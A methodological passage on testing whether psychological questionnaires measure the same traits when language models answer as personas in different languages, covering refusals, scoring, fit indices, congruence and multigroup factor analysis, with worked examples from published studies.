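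The remedy is to use both orders, choosing one at random for each item so that the effect goes into the residuals. Asking each item in both orders and averaging the answers also works if the effects are equal and opposite. Giving one order to half the personas and the other to the rest, for the whole questionnaire, inflates the covariance between items keyed the same way. For example, if the order moves every answer up or down by 0.4, it adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the covariance of each such pair. If the loadings are 1 and the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6, the covariance should be 0.36 but comes out as 0.52, so nearly a third of it comes from the order. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used both orders and asked for the full answer phrase instead of a number.

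The researcher must also decide how to turn the model's output into a score. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit, supports reading the probabilities the model assigns to the options, restricting its output to valid options, and classifying a free-text answer afterwards. Averaging the options, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected score without sampling noise. However, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found that these probabilities depend heavily on how the options appear. They presented the same political questions with the options in two formats and two orders. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the agreement between versions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.27 with the probabilities of the first output token, 0.74 with restricted output and 0.76 with classified free text.

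Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between average scores from direct answers and from probabilities, so the choice of method may matter less for means than for individual answers. The method should at least be the same in both languages. If one language has expected scores and the other has single sampled answers, the residual variances will differ and the test of strict invariance will fail. Restricting the output also has the drawback of forcing an answer from a model that would otherwise have refused.

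### How many reverse-keyed items to keep

Reverse-keyed items often load weakly or form a factor of their own, so dropping them may improve the fit. It also removes the protection they give against a general change in readiness to agree. If a scale has f forward-keyed and r reverse-keyed items, and every raw answer rises by a, the scale mean changes by

a(f − r) / (f + r)

If every answer rises by 0.2, the score on a scale with six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items doesn't change. With eight forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, the score rises by 0.07, and with twelve forward-keyed items and no reverse-keyed ones, it rises by 0.2. A scale with equal numbers of each is therefore best, and researchers should keep all the reverse-keyed items in the first analysis even if they worsen the fit. Researchers can at least see a poor fit, whereas dropping the items can make the scale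 appear invariant when it isn't.

Making new reverse-keyed items by adding "not" is riskier. When Salecha and colleagues reversed all 100 items with negations, the effect of batch size on GPT-4 fell by about half, so the negated items were not exact opposites of the originals. A translator can also omit a negation, though this error is easy to spot because the item's loading changes sign.

### Refusals as data

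Shao and colleagues treated unanswered items as a separate result. Their seven instruments covered personality, moral foundations, thinking style, utilitarian judgement, moral disengagement, social dominance and sadistic impulses. They ran the nine models five times per language and sent every item in a separate request. The models could answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. The table shows the share of items with no valid answer.

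| | English | Chinese | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 17.16% | 9.48% | 13.32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (highest) | 44.90% | 30.71% | 37.81% |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.06% | 6.45% | 20.26% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (lowest) | – | – | 1.94% |

Every model left more items unanswered in English. Missing answers also varied by subject, and models gave no valid answer to 27.44% of items on emotional stability but to less than 3.4% of those on social dominance or sadistic impulses. This may be because models reject cruel statements more readily than they describe feelings they may not have.

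These rates understate how often the models declined. If a model refused, answered "N/A" or gave an unusable answer, Shao and colleagues sent the item again, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. A model that declined an item 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, would decline all five times only 17% of the time, so the item would usually be counted as answered.

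Language changed the shape of the profiles. Scores for purity, loyalty, authority, social dominance and extraversion were generally higher in Chinese than in English, while those for fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness were generally lower. The size of the changes varied between models and was smallest for GPT-5.4. Even so, a classifier trained on the English answers could identify which of the nine models had given a set of Chinese answers with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance.

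For individual items, Shao and colleagues subtracted each model's English answer from its Chinese answer. They do not present these differences as differential item functioning. The differences do not compare answers at the same trait level, so they can single out the wrong items. Suppose that agreeableness really is 0.3 lower in Chinese and that all ten items have loadings of 1. If nine items drop by 0.3 and one does not move, the raw differences will single out the nine that work properly. They will miss the tenth, whose intercept is 0.3 higher in Chinese.

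### Reducing refusals with a prompt

*AIPsychoBench* contains 777 items from 21 questionnaires in English, Chinese, French, Russian, German, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. The translations come from Microsoft's machine translation, and two researchers checked a sample. To prevent refusals, the prompt asks the model to play a person taking a psychological test and to answer with its "authentic emotions and thoughts". Across six models, this prompt raised the average share of valid answers from 70.12% to 90.40%. GPT-4's share rose from 56.52% to 97.70%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 49.94% to 77.91%.

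The prompt also changed the scores, by an average of 3.3% of the maximum score where they rose and 2.1% where they fell. A jailbreak prompt, designed to get round a model's safeguards, changed them by 9.8% and 6.9%. However, these comparisons include only items that the model also answered without the prompt, so they can't show whether the prompt distorts answers to items that the model would otherwise have refused. The prompt also presents the items as a psychological test, and Salecha and colleagues found that this was enough to make GPT-4's answers more socially desirable.

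*AIPsychoBench* divides its questionnaires into 112 subscales. In 43 of them, scores in other languages differed from the English scores by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Japanese and Chinese scores were about 9% higher on a perfectionism subscale, and Japanese scores for optimism were 6.4% lower. The smallest differences are not much larger than the average effect of the prompt. If the prompt works better in one language than another, it could account for part of them.

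### Scoring the answers that are still missing

Some researchers may be tempted to count a refusal as the neutral option, which is 3 on a five-point scale. Suppose that the model refuses an item with probability p, whatever the persona's trait level. The expected score at trait level η is then

(1 − p)(τ + λη) + 3p = [τ + p(3 − τ)] + (1 − p)λη

If refusals are scored as 3 and the model refuses an item with probability p, the item's intercept moves towards 3 and its loading is multiplied by 1 − p. For example, suppose an item has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8 in both languages, and the model refuses it at roughly Kimi-K2's rates, 34% in English and 6% in Chinese. The intercept becomes 3.66 in English and 3.94 in Chinese, and the loading becomes 0.53 in English and 0.75 in Chinese.

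If all the items are like this one, the metric and scalar tests both pass and wrongly indicate invariance. Multigroup CFA allows the latent variance and mean to differ between languages, so it can fit the smaller English loadings as less variation among the personas in English, and the lower intercepts as a lower latent mean. The analyst then reports a difference in the trait that came entirely from refusals. If the model refuses only some of the items, only their loadings shrink, and the metric test can fail even though the items work identically whenever the model answers them.

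There are three better approaches.

| Method | What it does with a missing answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information maximum likelihood | Fits the factor model to whichever items each respondent answered | Bias if refusal depends on what the missing answer would have been |
| Multiple imputation | Fills each gap several times with plausible values, then combines the results | The same bias, and loadings that look too similar if one imputation model ignores differences between languages |
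| Modelling refusal separately | Estimates the tendency to refuse alongside the trait and lets the two correlate | Results that depend on an assumed link between refusal and the trait |

Full-information maximum likelihood and multiple imputation both assume that, once the observed answers are taken into account, refusal does not depend on what the missing answer would have been. This assumption fails if personas that would have given low answers refuse more often than others with the same observed answers. The data can't show directly whether this happens, because the answers are missing. Frequent refusals on items about feelings don't by themselves break the assumption.

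Full-information maximum likelihood is a reasonable default for handling missing answers when refusals are rare. When refusals are common or very uneven between languages, the researcher should also model refusal separately and check whether the conclusion changes. If a missing answer has no sensible value, as when a model declines an item about its family because it has none, it is better to remove the item from both languages than to guess an answer.

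### Checks before the analysis

Three simple tables, made separately for each group, can reveal problems before the researcher fits any factor model.

- **Variance of each item.** An item that gets the same answer from every persona in one language has no loading to estimate there. It has to come out of both languages, but the researcher should report it, because an item that varies only in English is already evidence that the questionnaire works differently.
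- **Use of each answer option.** If no persona chooses 1 in Chinese, a model for ordered answers cannot place the threshold between 1 and 2. Merging options 1 and 2 in both languages solves this, while merging them only in Chinese would create a difference.
- **Missing answers by item and group.** The table should show first attempts as well as the final result after any retries. It should also separate refusals from answers that the software could not read, since a parser that misses a common Chinese phrase is much easier to fix than a refusal.

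## Testing whether the same factors appear in every group

The configural step checks whether the same factor model describes the answers in every group. For a 12-item agreeableness scale, the researcher fits a single factor to the English answers, then to the Chinese answers. If the questionnaire measures several traits, the model also fixes each item's loading at zero on the factors that item isn't meant to measure. If the fit is acceptable in each language, the researcher fits both groups together, with all loadings, intercepts and residual variances free to differ between languages. This joint model is the baseline for the later steps, which measure how much the fit worsens when parameters have to be equal across languages.

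When the same personas answer in both languages, the paired model described earlier replaces the joint one. With 12 items, it fits 85 free parameters to 324 observed means, variances and covariances, which leaves 239 degrees of freedom. It is still worth fitting each language alone to see where any misfit comes from.

### The four usual fit indices

All the indices except SRMR are calculated from chi-square (χ²), which measures the gap between the observed covariances and those the model predicts. If the model is correct, χ² is on average about equal to its degrees of freedom (df). A large sample can make even a small gap statistically significant. In *Share, Rotate, Split* (2025), a study of student group work, χ² was 2,963 with 203 df, but all the other indices were acceptable.

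Two of these indices also use a baseline model in which no items are correlated. Writing χ²₀ and df₀ for the baseline, N for the number of respondents, p for the number of items, and r and r̂ for the observed and predicted correlations, the formulas are

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

TLI = 1 − (χ²/df − 1) / (χ²₀/df₀ − 1)

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1)))

SRMR = √(2Σ(r − r̂)² / (p(p + 1)))

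For CFI and RMSEA, a negative value of χ² − df counts as zero.

| Index | What it measures | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes | At least 0.95 |
| TLI (Tucker-Lewis index) | The same, with a penalty for extra parameters | At least 0.95 |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit per degree of freedom | At most 0.06 |
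| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical error in a predicted correlation | At most 0.08 |

When groups are independent, the joint χ² is the sum of each group's χ², so a good fit in one language can hide a poor fit in the other. Suppose 300 respondents per language take the 12-item scale, and the model has 54 degrees of freedom in each group. If χ² is 54 in English and 130 in Chinese, RMSEA is 0 in English and 0.069 in Chinese. Most software multiplies the joint RMSEA by the square root of the number of groups, which gives a passing value of 0.048.

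Models fitted to human data also often miss a cut-off. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathic a technology seems to people. The configural model had a CFI of 0.974, a TLI of 0.966 and an SRMR of 0.031, but its RMSEA of 0.082 missed the cut-off. The researchers accepted the two-factor structure in both languages, which seems reasonable given the other three values.

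### Why the cut-offs can mislead

The usual cut-offs come from simulations that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler published in 1999, which used standardised loadings between 0.70 and 0.80. A language model's answers to similar items can correlate much more strongly than those loadings imply. Suppose one pair of items on a 12-item scale correlates 0.05 more strongly than the factor predicts. In a large sample, RMSEA is about 0.01 if every loading is 0.6 but about 0.07 if every loading is 0.95, while SRMR stays below 0.01 and CFI stays at about 0.99 or higher. RMSEA rises because χ² depends on the size of the error relative to the variance the factor leaves unexplained, which is only about 10% of each item's variance at a loading of 0.95.

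Near-duplicate respondents can make a correct model appear to fit badly. If a correct model has a χ² of 54 on 54 degrees of freedom with 100 personas, duplicating the personas so that each appears ten times raises χ² to about 545 and RMSEA from 0 to 0.095. Hundreds of personas with almost identical descriptions can have a similar effect.

Compressed answers are harder to judge because the answers are whole numbers, so compression usually means that most personas choose the same option. If 95 of 100 personas choose 4, the item's correlations depend on the other five, and a few changed answers can produce or remove a factor. If answers could take any value, moving each one halfway towards the item's mean would leave all the correlations, and therefore the fit, unchanged.

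The indices can therefore disagree. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) fitted a five-factor model to five language models' answers to a questionnaire about how students regulate their learning. CFI ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. For Gemini, SRMR was 0.06, which passes, but RMSEA was 0.14, which clearly fails. Researchers should report all four indices and the largest individual errors in the predicted correlations, because a model can pass on one index and still fit poorly.

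### An early failure with the Big Five

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They had each model play 100 personas, each described in a few short statements about topics like diet, hobbies and work. They sent the items either in separate requests or in one conversation that included the earlier answers. The table shows the results of a five-factor CFA, with a range where the two methods gave different values.

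| Respondents | CFI | RMSEA | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.70–0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.12 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Llama 2 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.20–0.39 | 0.85–0.94 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

The reliability of the models' answers looked acceptable even though the factor model fitted badly. This can happen because alpha depends on the average correlation between items, regardless of how those correlations are arranged. Suppose a 12-item scale splits into two clusters of six, with correlations of 0.8 within each cluster and 0.1 between them. Alpha would be about 0.90, but a single factor would describe the answers poorly.

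This poor fit is why Sühr and colleagues stopped before multigroup CFA, since adding equality constraints could only have made it worse.

The comparison with people is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. The human CFI also missed the cut-off, and it came from a different inventory, the 50-item IPIP markers. Fitting each trait separately gave GPT-4 an average CFI of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.79 for people on the BFI-2. Splitting each trait into three narrower facets lowered GPT-4's CFI to between 0.50 and 0.55, whereas the figure for people was 0.90. The facet comparison may be unfair to GPT-4, because the model fitted to GPT-4's answers required the facets to be uncorrelated, while the human figure, taken from the BFI-2's original paper, probably comes from a model that allows correlations.

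The sample was also small. With 60 items and 100 respondents, χ² is about a third too large even when the model is correct, according to a standard approximation by Maurice Bartlett. This alone would give an RMSEA of about 0.057. The observed values were between 0.10 and 0.39, so the small sample can't fully explain them. Sühr and colleagues also scored refusals as 3, which, as shown earlier, weakens the loadings of the refused items.

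Despite these problems, the poor fit is convincing because a separate analysis supported it. In a principal component analysis, none of the three models' answers produced the five blocks of items found in people's answers. GPT-4's answers only partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and the other two models' answers did not separate them. The result applies to three models from 2023 answering in a single language.

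### Factors that replicate but fit badly

Human traits may be the wrong ones to look for. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing items about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing too readily and adding disclaimers. Exploratory factor analysis, which lets every item load on every factor, gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras kept 100 of the 240 items.

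A strict CFA of these factors had a CFI of only 0.528. Yet when Contreras compared the first 15 runs of each model with the last 15, all five factors reappeared almost unchanged. He measured this with Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings a in one solution and b in the other, it is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² Σb²)

As before, 1 means proportional loadings. Researchers often treat 0.95 or more as equivalence. The lowest value for the five factors was 0.957.

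The two results are compatible because CFA fit and congruence measure different things. A strict CFA fixes hundreds of secondary loadings at zero, so many small departures from zero add up to a poor fit. Congruence measures only whether the same pattern of loadings recurs, even if that pattern includes many secondary loadings. A researcher comparing languages needs a pattern that recurs in each language and a factor model that describes it well enough to estimate latent means.

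The high congruence is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both halves contained the same 25 models, so it mainly shows that these models answer consistently from run to run. Contreras ran a harder test by leaving out each developer's models in turn. The factors usually reappeared, with a median congruence of 0.981 for the worst-matching factor, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence for verbosity was only 0.611.

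### How much congruence to expect by chance

Two sets of loadings can be highly congruent without matching item by item if all the loadings are positive. For example, two unrelated sets spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 have an expected congruence of about 0.96, which is above a fixed threshold of 0.95 for equivalence.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, calculated a chance baseline for factor congruence. They had 37 models answer four work questionnaires in Lithuanian as 100 real employees, using profiles that gave details such as age, role and sector. For each questionnaire, they extracted three factors from each model's answers, matched them to the factors of 263 human respondents and calculated congruence. To get the baseline, they shuffled the item labels 500 times and repeated the comparison.

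| Questionnaire | Mean congruence | Mean after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest average congruence, but it was only about 0.1 above chance, while the slightly lower average for work performance was far above chance. The seven models that did not pass on work performance had no valid factor solution. A researcher can use the same method across languages by shuffling the items of the Chinese solution before comparing it with the English one.

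Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that subscales tended to merge. They divided the average correlation between items from different subscales by the average correlation within those subscales, and counted a ratio of 0.85 or more as a failure to distinguish the subscales. On average, 67% of subscale pairs failed in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the human answers. A model might treat a hard-working persona as good at everything, which would merge doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues into a single factor. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, but they also sent all 68 items in one request, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

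The models' higher alpha values have been attributed partly to a narrower range of answers, but narrowing all answers in proportion leaves alpha unchanged. A more likely reason is that the models' answers vary less in ways specific to each item, which would also make subscales merge.

The study compared languages using 30 of the personas. Item means differed by 0.26 points on average between Lithuanian and English, but by only 0.05 points between repeated runs in one language. The language affected the answers, but these means can't show whether the factors were the same in both languages. Thirty personas would be too few for a factor analysis of questionnaires this long, and even with 100, the three-factor CFA did not converge reliably.

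### Better fits from partly human data

The best fits came from a design in which people had supplied some of the answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, used two surveys of real people, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles. They kept about 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and had three language models predict the rest. They then fitted the factor model already validated for each survey.

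| Source of the data | CFI, automated cars | CFI, light vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 80% known | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 50% known | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 20% known | No solution | No solution |
| Mistral 4 Small, 20% known | 0.999 | 0.946 |

With 80% of the answers known, most of the covariance still came from people. In the 22-item car survey, both answers to a given pair of items were human for about 66% of respondents. That share fell to 24% with half the answers known and to 3% with 20% known. At 20%, the factor model also stopped converging for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl conclude that the language models preserved the human structure when at least half the answers were known, but the factor model for Gemini's light-vehicle survey data did not converge at 50% either.

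A CFI above the human value is not necessarily better. With half the answers known, Gemini's data for the car survey had a CFI of 0.996 but an RMSEA of 0.120. Very strong correlations between items can produce this combination. Human answers to the same survey also failed on RMSEA, at 0.099. Two data sets can also have similar fit but different loadings, because the CFA estimated the loadings separately for each data set.

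Fully simulated answers can also fit when the questionnaire is short. Cipriani and colleagues (*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*) had GPT-4o-mini play about 300 British people per study, described only by age, gender and ethnicity. The intended factors appeared in three of the four studies, and multigroup CFA supported configural invariance between the simulated and human answers. The simulated answers also passed a full invariance test between male and female personas. Few studies have run such a test between groups of personas, but this one had only about 150 personas per group and could have missed moderate differences. Cipriani and colleagues also averaged each item over three versions of the prompt, which removes some noise and may improve the fit.

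These studies differ in at least three ways that could explain their results.

| Study | Source of differences between respondents | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 short personas | Five human factors fit 60 items |
| Contreras | 25 models | The models' own factors return in new runs |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | 100 employee profiles | Loadings resemble human ones more than chance predicts |
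| Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl | Real people's earlier answers | Human factors fit the completed data |
| Cipriani and colleagues | About 300 demographic profiles | Human and simulated answers share factors |

The type of questionnaire also matters, because a short scale about one topic is much easier to fit than 60 items covering five broad traits. The results therefore do not show whether newer models have become better at reproducing factors. Testing that would require using the same questionnaire, personas and CFA with old and new models.

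### Values arranged in a circle

The values in Schwartz's theory form a circle, so they need a different factor model from the usual one, in which the factors are clearly separate and each item belongs to only one. *Whose Values?* (2025) quotes Schwartz and two co-authors, who compare the values to "the circular continuum of colors". Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and self-direction, have compatible goals and tend to be important to the same people. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

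*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) spaces the 19 values equally around the circle, about 19 degrees apart. In a perfect circle, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours correlate at about 0.95 and opposites at nearly −1. Correlations were much weaker in *Value Faces* (2026), which rated the values people expressed in conversations. The average fell from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites.

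When neighbouring values correlate very strongly, a CFA with 19 factors can produce impossible estimates, such as correlations above 1. One alternative is to use two uncorrelated factors and fix each value's loadings at the cosine and sine of its angle on the value circle. Configural invariance then means that the values keep the same order around the circle in every language. Another is to test small groups of neighbouring values. Each group needs at least two values, because the revised PVQ has only three items per value, and a one-factor model of three items has no degrees of freedom, so it nearly always fits perfectly. Two neighbouring values with six items give eight degrees of freedom in each language.

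Value researchers usually centre the answers first by subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. This removes differences in how highly people rate everything, but it also makes each respondent's centred ratings add up to zero. Any one rating can then be calculated from the others, so the covariance matrix can't be inverted and ordinary maximum likelihood estimation fails. Centring also pushes correlations down. If 19 values are unrelated and equally variable, they correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, after centring. For CFA, it is therefore better to keep the original ratings and account for their general level by adding a factor on which every item has the same loading.

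In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen and colleagues examined which prompts make a model's answers form the circle. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, answered the revised PVQ 300 times with each of five prompts. Rozen and colleagues mapped the 19 values for each set of answers, placing strongly correlated values close together. They rotated each map to match one based on 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between corresponding values, so a smaller sum means a closer match.

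| Prompt | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A persona written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| A person who holds a stated value | 0.10–0.23 |

Naming a value, such as protecting nature, gave the closest match or tied for it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. With the questionnaire alone, the answers were inconsistent or hardly varied.

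The success of naming a value is partly built into the method. Rozen and colleagues found that the model rated the named value highest and gave lower ratings to values further round the circle, roughly following a wave. Suppose the rating of a value at angle θ is c + b cos(θ − α), where α is the angle of the named value. If the researcher names all 19 values equally often, the covariance between the values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is

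(b² / 2) cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

This is a perfect circle, even though every persona has the same curve, rotated to a different angle. The result shows that the model connects each value with its neighbours, which the prompt never mentions. But the prompt supplies all the differences between personas, so the circle doesn't show that characters described by their jobs and families would differ in the same way. The other prompts test that better, and their results varied widely between models.

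*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar arrangement in the internal activity of language models. Two components explained 72.5% of the variation among ten directions that represent values, and related values formed clusters. This makes it more plausible that models have learned how values are related, but it does not test the questionnaire. The distances in Rozen and colleagues' study do not test invariance either, because they have no established cut-off and do not measure the loadings of individual items.

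### What to do when the factors do not match

If the factor model fits in English but not in Chinese, the questionnaire works differently in the two languages, which is worth reporting. If it fits in neither, the language may have made no difference, and the researcher should first look for refusals, items with almost no variation, and translation errors.

One option is exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM), which keeps the expected number of factors but lets every item load on all of them. It suits questionnaires in which each item mainly measures one trait but also slightly measures others. It does not always produce a good fit; Contreras's CFI rose only from 0.528 to 0.646. ESEM also needs more data, because with 60 items and five factors it has 220 more free parameters per group than an ordinary CFA. This rules it out for samples of about 100 personas.

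Using fewer factors makes sense if two subscales have merged in every language. The researcher can then compare the broader factor, but should give it a new name, because a mixture of agreeableness and conscientiousness doesn't measure either trait on its own. Merging does not always improve the fit. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* also tried a four-factor model, and the CFI for every language model stayed the same to two decimal places. The researcher should choose the new model using half of the personas and test it on the other half, since a model adjusted to fit one set of answers will nearly always fit those answers better.

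If no common factor model fits, the researcher can still report how each item's answers differ between languages. A statement such as "the model agreed less often in Chinese that it finds fault with others" doesn't require a latent trait, and it is more useful than an average over items that don't belong together. But the researcher can't go on to test for equal loadings and intercepts, or report a difference in latent means, because there is no common trait to compare.

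## Testing equal loadings and equal intercepts

Once the same factor model fits acceptably in both languages, the researcher refits it with loadings constrained to be equal across languages (the metric model), and then with intercepts constrained to be equal as well (the scalar model). Each added set of constraints can only worsen the fit or leave it unchanged, so the researcher must judge whether the fit worsened by more than chance would explain.

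### What the two models hold equal

For every item j, the constraints are

metric: λⱼ in English = λⱼ in Chinese

scalar: also τⱼ in English = τⱼ in Chinese

Equal loadings restrict the covariances between items. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the loadings of items 1 and 2, and ψ (psi) is the variance of the latent trait in a group, the covariance between the two items is λ₁λ₂ψ. With the same loadings in both languages, only ψ can differ, so every covariance has to change by the same factor. Suppose each pair of three items has a covariance of 0.36 in English. If all three covariances are 0.18 in Chinese, the loadings can still be equal if the trait variance is half as large. If items 1 and 2 still have a covariance of 0.36 but item 3 has a covariance of only 0.18 with each of them, the loadings can't be equal, because item 3 has become half as sensitive to the trait relative to items 1 and 2.

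Equal intercepts require the difference between an item's English and Chinese means to equal its loading times the difference in latent means.

A latent trait has no natural unit or zero, so the analyst must set both, usually by fixing its variance at 1 and its mean at 0. In the configural model, each language needs its own unit and zero. Equal loadings carry the English unit over to Chinese, so the analyst can estimate the Chinese trait variance. Equal intercepts carry over the zero, so the analyst can estimate the Chinese latent mean. Without equal intercepts, one could raise the Chinese latent mean by any amount c, lower each intercept by λⱼc, and predict the same item means.

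For a 12-item scale with one factor and separate respondents in each language, the models are as follows.

| Model | Loadings | Intercepts | Chinese trait variance | Chinese latent mean | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Free | Free | Fixed at 1 | Fixed at 0 | 108 |
| Metric | Equal | Free | Free | Fixed at 0 | 119 |
| Scalar | Equal | Equal | Free | Free | 130 |
| Strict (also equal residual variances) | Equal | Equal | Free | Free | 142 |

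The 12 items have 12 means and 78 variances and covariances per language, or 180 values across the two languages. The configural model has 72 free parameters, which leaves 108 degrees of freedom. The metric model has 12 fewer loadings to estimate but one more trait variance, so it gains 11 degrees of freedom. The scalar model then has 12 fewer intercepts to estimate but one more latent mean, so it also gains 11. With p items and m factors, a comparison of two groups gains p − m degrees of freedom at each step. The gains are the same when the same personas answer in both languages.

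Some analysts set the unit by fixing one item's loading at 1 in both languages. This doesn't change the overall fit, but it requires assuming that the item is equally sensitive to the trait in both languages, which matters when the analyst later tests items individually.

### Two ways to judge the loss of fit

The chi-square difference test subtracts the χ² of the model with fewer equality constraints from the χ² of the model with more. If the model with fewer constraints is correct and the extra constraints hold, the difference follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the extra constraints add.

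Because this test rejects equality over even tiny differences when the sample is large, Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed in 2002 that researchers look at the drop in CFI instead. Based on simulations, they suggested that a drop of more than 0.01 counts against the added equalities. In 2007, Fang Fang Chen published simulations that supported a similar limit, and she added others, including a rise of 0.015 in RMSEA. For small samples, she recommended a stricter CFI limit of 0.005.

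The two approaches use the same ingredients. From the formula for CFI,

drop in CFI = (Δχ² − Δdf) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where Δχ² and Δdf are the increases from one model to the next, and χ²₀ and df₀ belong to the baseline model with uncorrelated items. The denominator grows in proportion to the number of respondents, so the CFI rule does not become stricter as the sample grows. It also grows with the number of items and the strength of their correlations.

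A model that passes the CFI rule can still give a misleading latent mean. Suppose 12 items have standardised loadings of 0.7, and six of them have intercepts 0.18 standard deviations higher in Chinese, although the trait level is the same in both languages. The scalar model lowers CFI by about 0.009, which passes, but it puts the Chinese latent mean about 0.13 standard deviations too high. With 300 respondents per language, the expected chi-square difference is about 40, twice the 5% critical value, so the chi-square test would nearly always detect the problem. The CFI rule alone is therefore not enough for a researcher who cares about a shift of this size.

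The change in CFI also doesn't measure how well the less constrained model fits. A drop from 0.83 to 0.82 is small, but neither model fits the answers well.

### Male and female personas

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* gives the clearest worked example on personas. In Study 2, GPT-4o-mini played 153 British men and 178 British women answering a 25-item questionnaire about confidence in one's computing skills. Cipriani and colleagues then tested whether the questionnaire worked the same way for both genders. With 25 items and six factors, the metric and scalar steps each add 19 degrees of freedom.

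| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | Increase in χ² | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 | 520 | – | .954 |
| Metric | 1151.36 | 539 | 36.87 | .953 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 | 558 | 272.61 | .932 |
| Strict | 1455.27 | 583 | 31.30 | .931 |

Equal loadings fail the chi-square test, because they raise χ² by 36.87, which is above the 5% critical value of 30.1 and slightly above the 1% value of 36.2. They easily pass the CFI rule, with a drop of 0.001. The two tests disagree because CFI divides by the amount by which the baseline model's χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom, which is large here. The configural model's excess is 594, or 4.6% of the baseline's, so the baseline's is about 12,900. Equal loadings add 36.87 − 19 = 17.87 to the configural excess, and 17.87 / 12,900 is about 0.001. To lower CFI by 0.01, they would have had to raise χ² by about 148, nearly five times the 5% critical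 value.

A denominator that large from 331 respondents implies that items typically correlate at about 0.8. When correlations are this strong, a loss of fit clearly greater than chance can look negligible next to the baseline. The loadings probably differ a little between the male and female personas, but not enough to matter for most purposes.

Equal intercepts fail both tests. The increase in χ² of 272.61 is nine times the critical value, and CFI drops by 0.021, twice the usual limit. RMSEA, calculated from the reported χ² values, rises from 0.083 to 0.097, which is just within Chen's limit. But Cipriani and colleagues had decided to accept a level of invariance only if both CFI and RMSEA stayed within their limits, so by their own rule their hypothesis of invariance across gender is not supported. They count it as supported, although they describe the evidence for scalar invariance as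 limited. When GPT-4o-mini plays a man and a woman with the same confidence, their expected answers to some items would differ, so the model's latent means for the two genders are not comparable as they stand.

Adding equal residual variances raises chi-square by 31.30 on 25 degrees of freedom, which is not significant. This is not evidence of strict invariance, because the strict model still includes the equal intercepts, which have already failed their test.

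A technical problem makes the metric result less certain. The researchers used robust maximum likelihood, which rescales χ² to allow for answers that are not normally distributed. The difference between two rescaled values does not follow a chi-square distribution, so it needs a correction. For Study 1's gender test, they report differences of 219.24 and 99.49 where plain subtraction gives 219.37 and 108.02, presumably because of this correction. A correction of that size would make no practical difference to 272.61, but 36.87 would no longer be significant if the correction reduced it by more than 18%.

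The prompts in Study 2 gave only an age and a gender, so personas of the same gender differed only in age and in the randomness of the output. Each persona's answers could also influence one another, because GPT-4o-mini answered the whole questionnaire in one request. The loadings therefore largely describe how the model connects age with confidence about computers, and the metric test shows whether it does so through the same items for men and women. Personas with varied jobs and histories might give a different result.

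Averaging the answers over three versions of the prompt can also hide a gender difference that appears with only one wording. The test result applies to the averaged answers and may not hold for single answers.

### The same test in all four studies

According to the abstract, the simulated data showed full invariance across gender. The individual results are more mixed.

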